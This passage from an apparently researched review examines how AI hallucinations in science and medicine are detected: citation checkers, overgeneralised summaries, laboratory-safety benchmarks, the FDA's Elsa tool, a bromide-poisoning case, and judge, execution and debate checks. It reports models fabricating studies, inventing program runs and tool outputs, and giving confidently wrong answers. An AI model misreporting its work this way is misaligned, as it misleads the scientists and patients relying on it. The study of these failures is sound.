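This gives a sensitivity of 96.8% and a precision of 95% (60/63). The checker agreed with experts much more closely than most judges in the earlier comparisons did, probably because it could compare each reference with a definite record.

The checker's usefulness depends on where it is used. The reviews had about 30 references each, of which three or four would be problematic at GPT-5.5's error rate. The checker would find nearly all of these and wrongly flag one sound reference in every two or three reviews. Applied to the 97 million references in Topaz's audit, it would produce about 1.4 million false alarms.

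Yesil Science presents the errors as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but the errors it describes are wrong identifiers. A reference with a wrong identifier is faulty, but the paper it names by title may well support the sentence. The 96.8% therefore measures how well the checker matched references to records, which doesn't establish that it would judge medical claims as accurately.

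*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used questions on orthopaedic guidelines, found that 49.34% of citations had entirely correct details. It calls this an upper bound on their reliability because nobody checked whether the papers supported the recommendations. The figure may not be a strict upper bound, though, because a small typing error counted the same as a wrong paper, so some citations in the other half may have been usable.

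### Does the paper support the claim?

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes two answers in which a version of GPT-4 that could search for sources made claims its citations didn't support. In one, it wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but the source it cited, which was real and relevant, had concluded the opposite. In the other, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, in which the current flows both ways.

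Both references would pass a database search. They might also pass a text-overlap metric, because the claims share most of their vocabulary with the sources. The defibrillator error depends on one technical word, like the confusion of "meta" with "para" in the descriptions of molecules.

In the same test, as few as 10% of Gemini Pro's responses were fully supported by their sources. Gemini Pro is now an old model, and the measure is strict, because one unsupported statement fails a whole response. If each response contained ten statements, and each statement had an independent 80% chance of being supported, only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of responses would pass. So few responses may pass even when a fairly high share of statements are supported.

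CiteVerify, a checking system from FirstPrinciples, checks separately whether a cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim. It first discards citations that it can't verify. For the rest, it retrieves the paper's abstract, and passages from the full text when needed, and decides whether the paper supports the claim, contradicts it or does not provide enough evidence. The gambling claim would count as contradicted, and the defibrillator dose as lacking enough evidence. This distinction is useful to a scientist because a contradicted claim is probably wrong, while one without enough evidence may be true and only need a better source.

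Reading the full text matters because an abstract often leaves out the detail that determines whether a paper supports the claim citing it. A dose or a type of device, for example, may appear only in the methods. A checker that read only the abstract could reject a sound citation for lack of evidence, or accept a bad one because the topic matched.

It is much less clear how often a machine and a clinician agree on whether a cited paper supports a claim. Neither Lotan and colleagues nor the study of ChatGPT-5's orthopaedic citations assessed support. Zhao and colleagues call the problem an open challenge and think that real papers cited for claims they do not make are more common than invented ones. Hosseini, in Retraction Watch, similarly thinks researchers are still far from being able to detect inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations.

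The experts who checked Kosmos could not see which papers it had cited, so they were not quite testing whether those papers supported its statements. A statement they judged accurate could still cite the wrong source.

People make citation errors too. According to CIDRAP, the *Lancet* letter cites systematic reviews showing errors in about one in four references in medical journals. This figure includes minor slips, but it means that a fair test of AI citations has to compare their error rate with that of human citations.

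### From one study to everyone

A summary can cite the right paper, report its result correctly and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured this by looking for three kinds of broad statement in 4,900 summaries by ten language models.

| Type of conclusion | Example |
|---|---|
| Restricted | "In the trial, 75% of patients who took the drug slept better." |
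| Generic: no number or quantifier, and not limited to the people studied | "The drug improves sleep." |
| Present tense: a past result becomes a current fact | "75% of patients who take the drug sleep better." |
| Action-guiding: a result becomes a recommendation | "Doctors should offer the drug to patients who sleep badly." |

The types can overlap. For example, "The drug improves sleep" is also in the present tense. A text counted as generalised if its conclusions contained at least one of the three types.

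In one real case, LLaMA 3.3 summarized a paper on dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The paper reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, most of whom would also have been on other treatment. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar in this group. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and it added the word "safe", although the paper's conclusion was about blood sugar and body weight.

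The models summarised 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. These are some of the results for the medical abstracts, as the percentage of texts with a generalised conclusion:

| | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
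| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.02 against a threshold of 0.025) and comes from one wording of the instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, but they did not test this.

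For the full articles, they compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). This ratio of odds is larger than the ratio of how often each group generalised. For example, if 40% of the human summaries did so, their odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.2, which corresponds to 76% of the models' summaries, a large difference but less than double the human rate.

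The human experts' summaries did not make clearly broader claims than the original articles, but the experts were writing for other doctors. A university press office might exaggerate more, and the study does not show how the models would compare with one.

### When is a broad claim wrong?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the original text but did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim, as it sometimes does. "Smoking causes lung cancer", for example, is generic and in the present tense, but it is not a hallucination. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% already contained a generalised conclusion, so scientists often write this way themselves. The study therefore measures how often models widened a claim, not how often they misled readers.

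Some of the changes also seem harmless. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee did not significantly increase one kind of irregular heartbeat. GPT-3.5 changed "did not" to "does not". A doctor would probably worry much less about this than about the word "safe" in the dulaglutide summary, but the method counts both as an overgeneralisation.

Two specialists in language and science communication classified the texts. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them again. Agreement was high (κ between 0.79 and 0.95), so people can evidently apply the criteria consistently. Deciding whether a generalisation is medically justified would need domain experts, who would probably agree less often.

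The criteria are mostly about grammar, so software could probably apply many of them, but a summary could easily satisfy them and still overstate the findings. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could have models report results in the past tense. A model might then write that dulaglutide "was effective and safe in young people with type 2 diabetes", which sounds more cautious but still omits the doses, the duration and the placebo. A better check would list the study's population, dose, comparison and duration, and look for each one in the summary. This resembles the detailed rubrics that helped the physics graders.

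Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, seems to make generalised conclusions less likely. Their odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. But most people use chatbots through websites that do not let them change the temperature.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models in March 2025, and most of them did worse than the older ones. That trend may not hold for the models of 2026, especially since Claude did not follow it. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* provides some more recent evidence. In that study, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a treatment guideline for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, and people reviewed the drafts by hand.

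They found 62 errors in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's. GPT invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from a study 15 times. Both models overstated the evidence, often describing modest effects as "practice-changing". Gemini reported individual study results more accurately than GPT (20 of 23 correct, compared with 16 of 26), but it was especially likely to present treatments from early trials as the standard of care. A checker that compared only the numbers would have scored Gemini's drafts higher and missed their most common exaggeration. To catch it, the checker would need a standard for how much evidence oncologists require before a treatment becomes standard care.

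## Laboratory safety, drug review and health advice

The errors in the lymphoma guideline drafts did no harm, because people read the drafts before any doctor could follow them. Language models now help to plan laboratory work, review drugs and answer questions about health, where a mistake can more directly affect someone's safety. Tests measure how often models make such mistakes, but on artificial tasks, while press reports and medical case reports describe real use but can't show how common the mistakes are.

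### Noticing a hazard

LabSafety Bench tests whether language models recognise dangers in biology, chemistry, physics and general laboratory work. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, it has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, with more than 3,000 open-ended tasks on identifying hazards and predicting their consequences. Its developers tested 19 models and found them consistently weak on the tasks most like real experiments.

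Multiple-choice questions make hazards easier to find. If a question asks which of four bottles a student must keep away from a flame, one of them has to be dangerous, but in a real laboratory nobody supplies the options. An open-ended task may also need a complete answer, and a model that usually identifies each of five hazards can still often miss at least one.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes control systems for automated laboratories, overstates the results of LabSafety Bench when it cites them as evidence that models often fail to identify hazards "during unsupervised operation". The models answered questions about laboratories but did not run one. The results are still a reason not to let a model work unsupervised, but they don't show how often it would cause an accident.

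### Planning for a laboratory robot

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is a later test that includes newer models and a comparison with people. The researchers used cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists to record 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Experts wrote the first tasks based on US workplace safety rules, GPT-5.2 generated more, and the researchers selected a balanced set. The tasks have four risk levels, from harmless to so dangerous that the robot should refuse.

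The models answered multiple-choice questions, which a program had generated and experts had corrected. In the open-ended part, they had to identify unsafe conditions and the harm these could cause, assess the risk, and write a plan. The researchers compared the answers with ones that human annotators had prepared. These are some of the results, in percent or points out of 100:

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Plan quality, graded by GPT-4o | Plans that matched the experts' | High-risk tasks underestimated |
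|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 86.6 | 50.0 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 73.7 | 42.1 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 82.3 | 41.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 78.4 | 32.9 | 28.6 |

On average, the models scored 32 points lower on the open-ended part than on the multiple-choice part, while the people scored less than five points lower. Multiple-choice scores also hid differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2% on multiple choice, but Claude was almost ten points ahead on the open-ended part.

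If the questions had four options each, lucky guesses would explain only about 8 of the 23 points between GPT-5.2's two scores. A model that knew 68.5% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 76.4%, the same as GPT-5.2.

The scoring method probably accounts for some of the rest. Six of the ten measures in the open-ended score depend on how closely a model's list of hazards matches the annotators' list. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe conditions the annotators marked, but only 42% of the conditions it named were on their list. The others could be false alarms or real hazards that the annotators left out, and a chemist would have to check which they are. A few unnecessary warnings also matter less in a laboratory than a missed hazard, but the score penalises both.

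The plans are the clearest case of a language-model judge missing what experts would catch. GPT-4o gave GPT-5.2's plans 86.6 and the people's plans 88.4, but only half of GPT-5.2's plans matched the experts', compared with 85.4% of the people's. The judge's grades alone would suggest that GPT-5.2 plans about as safely as a trained person. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judge is too optimistic and doesn't penalise subtle safety violations.

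This is probably right, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. A plan that omits one precaution could earn most of the judge's marks and still fail to match the experts' plan. A safe plan that takes a different approach could also fail to match it, so Sun and colleagues treat the match rate mainly as a reference. The people's high match rate suggests that such cases were fairly rare, at least among people with the same kind of training.

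The percentages imply about 70 high-risk tasks. GPT-5.2 assessed 47 of them correctly and underestimated the danger in the other 23. The direction of these errors is partly unavoidable, because a model can't overestimate the risk of a task that is already at the highest level. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underestimation rate is about 23% to 45%, so its ten-point difference from Gemini 3 Pro could easily be due to chance.

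Some of the failures came from poor vision rather than missing knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. A model that can identify a liquid as dangerous may still fail to detect the beaker that contains it. The models in the table are all at least about a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

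Once a person or a model has read the labels, software could catch some of these errors by looking up whether two substances are safe to store together. A chemist would still have to decide whether the whole plan is safe, particularly if the danger depends on the condition of the equipment or the order of the steps.

### Several readings below the limit

Some hazards come from a combination of conditions that would each be acceptable alone. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) gave five models sensor readings from 60 scenarios. The models almost always detected when a single reading exceeded its limit. But when several readings were high at once, each still below its limit, no model ever gave a precautionary warning.

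A simple alarm can already detect a single reading above its limit, so the models were least useful where such an alarm also fails. Fixed rules can cover some combinations of readings. For mixtures of airborne chemicals, US workplace rules require dividing each concentration by its limit, and the sum of the results must not exceed 1. Three vapours, each at 40% of its limit, give a total of 1.2, which is too high. For other combinations, such as heat and vibration, someone who knows the equipment would have to decide when a warning is necessary.

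All five models failed every time, perhaps partly because of how the instructions were worded, for example if the wording draws attention to the individual limits. The models were also fairly old or small, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models.

### Confident answers in ChemBench

A chemist who uses a model's answer also needs to know when to doubt it. ChemBench, published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, tested how well models answer chemistry questions and how well they judge their own reliability. According to Körner's *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, Kevin Jablonka's team at the University of Jena collected more than 2,700 questions based on typical chemistry courses and compared the models with 19 experienced chemists. The chemists could use Google and chemistry software for part of the study. Most of the models relied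 only on their training, and two agents that could use tools did worse than the best models without tools.

The best models outscored the chemists. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that they did so in every topic area. But the chemists sometimes admitted they could not answer with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence.

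Jablonka found this especially noticeable in questions about nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which reveal a molecule's structure through the signals of its atoms. In a simple hydrogen spectrum, each distinct kind of hydrogen atom gives its own signal. Ethanol has three kinds, so it gives three signals. Dimethyl ether has the same atoms, but its six hydrogens are all equivalent, so it gives only one. To predict a spectrum, a model has to work out which atoms are equivalent. The models sometimes made fundamental errors while giving a clear answer.

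Software could catch many of these errors, because a chemistry toolkit can identify the equivalent atoms in a structure and count the groups. Interpreting a measured spectrum is harder because signals can overlap and the sample may contain impurities. A chemist would probably need to check the interpretation.

Misplaced confidence can be more dangerous than a slightly lower score. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 safety questions correctly. The first is confident about 72 answers, of which 70 are right. A chemist who checks the other 28 will find 18 of the 20 errors. The second is confident about all 100, so the chemist has to check every answer or guess which ones are wrong.

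The models' lead over the chemists also needs qualification. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model can often answer ChemBench questions by eliminating options, without reasoning about the chemistry. It also notes that scores barely differ between models, with GPT-4o at 61% and the reasoning model o1 at 64%. In addition, no chemist specializes in every field the questions cover.

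*ChemInsight* is less favourable than ChemBench, reporting that current models still do worse than human experts on chemistry tasks. Scores were low even though eight of the models tested were among the latest reasoning models. The two results may be compatible, because Jablonka's praise for the models concerns demanding textbook-type questions. Success on those is weak evidence that a model can safely advise on an unfamiliar experiment.

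### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs can go on sale, launched a language-model assistant called Elsa for its staff. At a conference that month, officials said they had taken critical steps to ensure it would not hallucinate, according to RAPS's *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate, unlikely to ever* (2025).

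CNN reported a different experience in July after speaking with six current and former FDA employees, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said that it made up studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) quotes one source: "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Elsa also lacked access to many of the documents that reviewers needed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *FDA's AI Tool for Drug Approval Faces Accuracy Concerns* (2025).

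Officials gave inconsistent replies. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. A spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the FDA, told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. But Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, like other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents or misrepresents drug research*.

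These reports are fairly good evidence that Elsa invented studies, because several employees described the problem and the official in charge accepted that it was possible. The reports don't show how often it happened or link an invented study to a decision about a drug. Staff complained partly about the time they spent checking Elsa's work, which suggests they caught at least some of the errors.

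A database lookup could have caught many of the invented studies, as it did with invented references in journals. But a drug application may also include unpublished trials, which public indexes of papers do not list. The software would have to search the company's submission too, or it would flag real trials as invented.

Staff also said that Elsa misrepresented real research. Software could check the numbers in a summary against those in the study, but a reviewer would have to decide whether the numbers supported the conclusion.

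Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. Discoveries in Health Policy's *News items* (2025) cites a CNN article in which an FDA employee said that if Elsa condensed 20 pages of drug research into one paragraph, there would be no way to know whether it had missed something a human reviewer would consider important. The paragraph could have such a gap even if every sentence were true and every reference real. To check for omissions, a reviewer would have to read the 20 pages, so the summary would save little time.

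Spot checks take less work but offer limited protection. Suppose 5% of summaries leave out something important, and reviewers compare ten summaries with the full documents. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the reviewers will probably find nothing wrong. Even if they find a problem, they learn little about the summaries they did not check.

### What happened to Elsa next

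Use of Elsa grew despite the complaints. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) reports agency figures showing that more than 70% of FDA staff used it by December 2025. The FDA also gave employees AI agents for more complex tasks, including work on premarket product reviews. The 70% probably includes many people who use Elsa for routine writing, so it doesn't show how much drug reviewers rely on it.

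In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The FDA and the health department told staff to switch to Google's Gemini or, in some contexts, to ChatGPT, according to a guest column in Clinical Leader (2026). Elsa moved from Claude to Gemini. The 2025 complaints, and any tests that the FDA ran on the old version, are therefore weak evidence about how often the current version makes mistakes.

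In May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and combined more than 40 sources and systems for applications and submissions into one platform, HALO. The platform may help with the missing documents that staff had complained about and make it easier to check a cited trial against the agency's own files. But a model with access to every document can still leave an important side effect out of a summary.

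Responsibility for overseeing these tools also became less clear. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Makary and Walsh had both left by July 2026. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, an expert on AI and drug regulation, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of the agency's AI work were unclear. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

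### A case of bromide poisoning

People who ask a chatbot about health often can't recognise its errors, whereas FDA reviewers can recognise many of Elsa's. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness. Within a day he became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

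His blood tests gave an odd result. Doctors calculate a figure called the anion gap by subtracting the chloride and bicarbonate levels from the sodium level. His was

141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The gap is normally positive because the calculation leaves out some of the negative ions in blood. A large negative gap suggests that one of the measurements is wrong. Here, the instrument had counted bromide as chloride. The doctors consulted poison control specialists and ruled out other causes. A dedicated test then found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range.

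Simple arithmetic showed that something was wrong with the measurements, but it took people who knew toxicology to work out what. The case report describes the doctors settling on bromide as the most likely cause from the test results, and the man seems to have explained what he had taken only after he improved. This appears to contradict Psychiatric Times (2025), which wrote that the laboratory results did not point to bromide poisoning until the doctors knew about his exposure.

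A man who had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, is unhealthy decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives, but too much of it can cause psychiatric and neurological symptoms. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well without medication two weeks after he left.

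The poisoning is well documented, but the doctors could not verify what ChatGPT told the man because they did not have his conversation log. They inferred from the timing that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning.

When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer mentioned that context matters but contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This doesn't show that the man received the same answer, since his question may have been different and earlier messages in a conversation affect the reply.

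If he did receive a similar answer, it may not have been a hallucination, because bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses. The answer would still mislead someone choosing what to put on his food. A grader that compared it with a chemistry answer key might well mark it correct.

Software could look up each substance a chatbot recommends in a toxicity database and add a warning, which would probably have covered sodium bromide. But unless the software could tell whether the user meant to eat the substance, it would also add warnings to many sensible answers for chemists. A toxicologist or doctor would find that out by asking. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a substitute for table salt.

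Developers can also test for this failure with a rubric that gives credit for asking about the intended use and for warning against eating the substance. A language-model judge could probably apply both criteria reliably. Someone would first have to realise that a question about replacing chloride might come from a person planning a diet, and medical experience would help with that.

OpenAI's response relied partly on users to check the answers. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism' syndrome*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users should not rely on outputs as their only source. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the company also said in 2025 that it was training its products to encourage people to seek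 professional advice. In this case, a search for the effects of eating sodium bromide would probably have revealed the danger, but a confident answer gives the user less reason to search.

One case can show that this kind of harm is possible, but not how common it is or whether a newer model would give the same answer. It also can't show what the man would have done without ChatGPT. He had studied nutrition in college, already followed an extremely restrictive diet and saw the change as a personal experiment, so he might have tried something similar anyway.

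## Proposed safeguards before results are used

OpenAI's terms make users responsible for checking ChatGPT's answers, but the man who ate sodium bromide did not know he needed to. Researchers and regulators have proposed checks to be made before anyone acts on a result. Most of the evidence for these checks comes from exam-style questions with known answers, but scientists rarely have a known answer to compare against when a model tells them something new.

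### Software for structures, a judge for explanations

*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) splits the grading of difficult chemistry problems between software and a language-model judge. Software first checks any structure, equation or calculated value. It can accept both CCO and OCC for ethanol, for example, because they describe the same chain of atoms from opposite ends. The judge grades explanations, such as an account of how a reaction works, against a rubric. For each rubric point, it gives a verdict, supporting evidence and a confidence level. People review borderline cases and low-confidence verdicts.

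A chemistry toolkit compares the molecules themselves, so this check avoids rejecting correct answers because of how they are written, a common error in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics.

The judge's confidence is the weak point, because nobody routinely reviews verdicts that are confident but wrong. If people had reviewed only the low-confidence verdicts on the Physics Olympiad papers, they would have missed the 87 marks that GPT-5.5 gave confidently but that differed from the examiners' marks by more than a point.

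Guo and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and describe the agreement between the judge and people as high, but give no figure with their results. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, was also one of the nine models tested. It scored lowest of the seven models that worked from images, with 23.2% on whole problems compared with 53.8% for Claude Opus 5, so there is no obvious sign of bias towards its own answers. A bigger concern may be that it graded explanations from models that solved these problems much better than it did. The rubric should help, but a correct explanation that its writers did not anticipate could still lose points.

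### Running the calculation

A computed check can also test whether a model did the calculation it describes. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 436 problems from 13 textbooks, mostly about the atmosphere. The models wrote a short program for each problem. The researchers ran each program and accepted its output if it was within 5% of the reference answer. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning did best, at 97.6%.

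This design is needed partly because models sometimes report the output of a program that never ran. ClimateGPT-70B, a model specialised in climate science, wrote a correct program for one problem, then made up a session with a nonexistent grading tool that showed a result of 1,500,000. The program actually returns 0.000005, the right answer, so someone who copied the number from the text would have been wrong by a factor of 300 billion.

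The opposite happened in an older test of atmospheric science. A model described running a program and got full credit because the output it reported matched the correct option. But the program used a reversed formula and would have given a different number.

Ran and colleagues confirmed ten invented runs, eight by the two ClimateGPT models and two by Qwen-3.6-27B, and found none by the leading models. Ten is a minimum, because they searched only for certain phrases in the models' final responses.

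Running a program proves where a number came from, but the method can still be wrong. One problem concerned air pollution on a completely overcast night and specified Turner's set of coefficients. GPT-5.5 used a different set but reported it as Turner's. DeepSeek V4 Pro made an error at an earlier step by assuming that air near the ground is always stable at night. Thick cloud slows how fast the ground cools, so the air on such a night is neutral. Only 2 of 48 attempts at this problem succeeded.

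The reference answer exposed these mistakes, but a scientist with a new problem would not have one. Asking several models and taking the most common answer is a poor substitute. On a problem about gravity, 27 of 48 attempts returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have selected it.

Models may share such errors because they use the same familiar method. To test this, the researchers changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method no longer applied. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned the exact number the usual method gives. The strongest configuration failed 3% of the altered problems whose originals it could solve, while the weakest failed 36%. The 3% may be too low, because the researchers kept an altered problem only if a leading model could solve it.

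### Why the automated auditors never decided alone

Ran and colleagues also used software and language models to look for defects in their own test. They found that these tools flagged too much, so an expert examined each flag before anything was changed and decided whether to repair the problem, regenerate part of it or remove it. Repaired problems then went through all the checks again. An expert also redid the calculation for every problem before the researchers finalized its reference answer.

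The search for invented runs flagged 26 responses, and the experts confirmed ten, a precision of 38%. The other 16 were false positives, including responses that only planned a program or described what it would return. Two language models had sorted the 26 responses first and agreed on 25, so most of the filtering did not need an expert.

A stricter audit had much better precision. The researchers examined another group's test, which had 67 question templates, and treated a template as suspect only if two conditions held:

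- Two auditor models both flagged it.
- Two other models, which solved it without seeing the answer key, either agreed on a different answer or disagreed with each other.

This rule flagged 21 templates. An expert reviewed them all and cleared two, where the key was correct but in a different unit. The remaining 19 give a precision of 90%. In ten of the 19, however, the two solvers had only disagreed with each other, which can also happen when a question is sound but hard. The audit doesn't measure sensitivity, and requiring several models to agree probably lets some faulty questions through.

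Expert review of every problem is practical for a 436-problem test that many people will use, but reviewing every result would be much harder for a laboratory whose models produce that many in a day.

### Experts who help to design the test

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that domain experts should be involved from the start of a test, which they say they learned "the hard way", because reviewing the results at the end is too late.

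The study used 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political consultant and a physician wrote the reference answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions, and an automated evaluator gave every answer 12 scores. In medicine, the total score indicated considerably more hallucination in the physician's answers than in GPT-3.5's.

The evaluator penalised the way doctors talk to patients. It counted factual claims and gave credit for references to recognised evidence. The physician scored 14.93 for claim density and 0 for references, while GPT-3.5 scored 4.97 and 1.78. When the researchers asked the physician what source he would cite if he had to, he answered "med school". His answers also contained more speculative language, because doctors often consider several diagnoses until test results arrive.

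The text-overlap metrics did not help either. They gave the experts' answers almost perfect scores, but those answers were also the reference texts, so the metrics compared each answer with itself.

On voting, the total scores were in the expected order, with 9.18 for the consultant and 11.03 for GPT-3.5, where a higher score means more hallucination. The consultant had helped write the voting questions, whereas the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves. This fits the researchers' argument, but so does the simpler explanation that voting rules usually have one legally correct answer, while a patient's first description of symptoms often does not point to a single diagnosis.

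The experiment is good evidence that these scores were invalid for medical answers, but weaker evidence that involving the physician earlier would have fixed them. It matters little that GPT-3.5 is an old model, because the problem was in the scores. Involving experts early is not enough, since academics wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and many of its answer keys were still wrong.

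Norman and colleagues consider the objection that experts, who commonly charge several hundred dollars an hour, cost too much. They reply that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many groups can reuse the same expert answers for years. The answers probably do last that long, but a test becomes less useful sooner, because models improve and published questions can end up in their training text.

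### Letting experts overrule the judge

In ChemJudge, a test of 471 chemistry questions, doctoral researchers from four branches of chemistry review the results from an AI judge and replace any score they disagree with. Liu, Bie and colleagues (2026) used the test in *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* to measure hallucination in OmniChem, their small chemistry model. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, starts with ten points per question and deducts one for each hallucination, or all ten if the answer is irrelevant.

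OmniChem had a hallucination rate of 4.71%, compared with 21.68% for a version without the three training stages under study. If OmniChem's rate is the share of all available points that were deducted, it lost about 222 of 4,710 points.

Liu and colleagues do not report how often the experts overruled the judge. Anyone who wants to use such a judge without experts needs that number more than the final rate. If the experts changed 5 of the 222 deductions and added none, Gemini would be nearly good enough on its own. If they changed 100, the test would be reliable only because of the experts. It would also help to know whether the experts mostly removed false alarms or added hallucinations that Gemini had missed.

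The experts assessed each answer independently, but they also checked the judge's deductions, so they may have read an answer less carefully if the judge had found nothing wrong with it. Expert review is also slow. The researchers compared eight versions of the model, which produced 3,768 answers in total. At five minutes each, one expert would need 314 hours to read them all.

The override also seems to have applied only to the final evaluation. During training, another judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored the model's answers, and those scores guided further training. If DeepSeek-R1 accepted certain false statements, the model could have learned to keep making them.

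Like Mol-Hallu's formula, the scoring treats all hallucinations as equally serious. A model could also lower its rate by writing less.

### Withholding answers that a model cannot defend

Experts would have less to read if a system could identify which of its answers are reliable. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) have two language models argue about a multiple-choice question.

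1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that the other model can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. The verifier then decides again, with a limit of 12 turns.
4. The answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. A person or a stronger model would handle the rest.

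The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier can catch a powerful but dishonest prover by asking the right questions. The mathematical guarantees of those proofs do not apply to language models, because the verifier may accept a bad argument or reject a good one. Only experiments can show how well the method works.

The prover-verifier method worked fairly well on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, 77% of the answers counted as high-confidence. Of these, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest.

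On 513 HLE questions, with GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, 59.0% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence | 157 | 110 | 267 |
| Withheld | 76 | 170 | 246 |

This check has a sensitivity of 61% (170/280) and a specificity of 67% (157/233) for finding errors. These figures are uncertain because HLE's answer keys contain mistakes, so some of the 110 high-confidence answers marked wrong may be right. But even if a quarter of them were, only about 69% of the high-confidence answers would be correct, which is too low to use them without another check.

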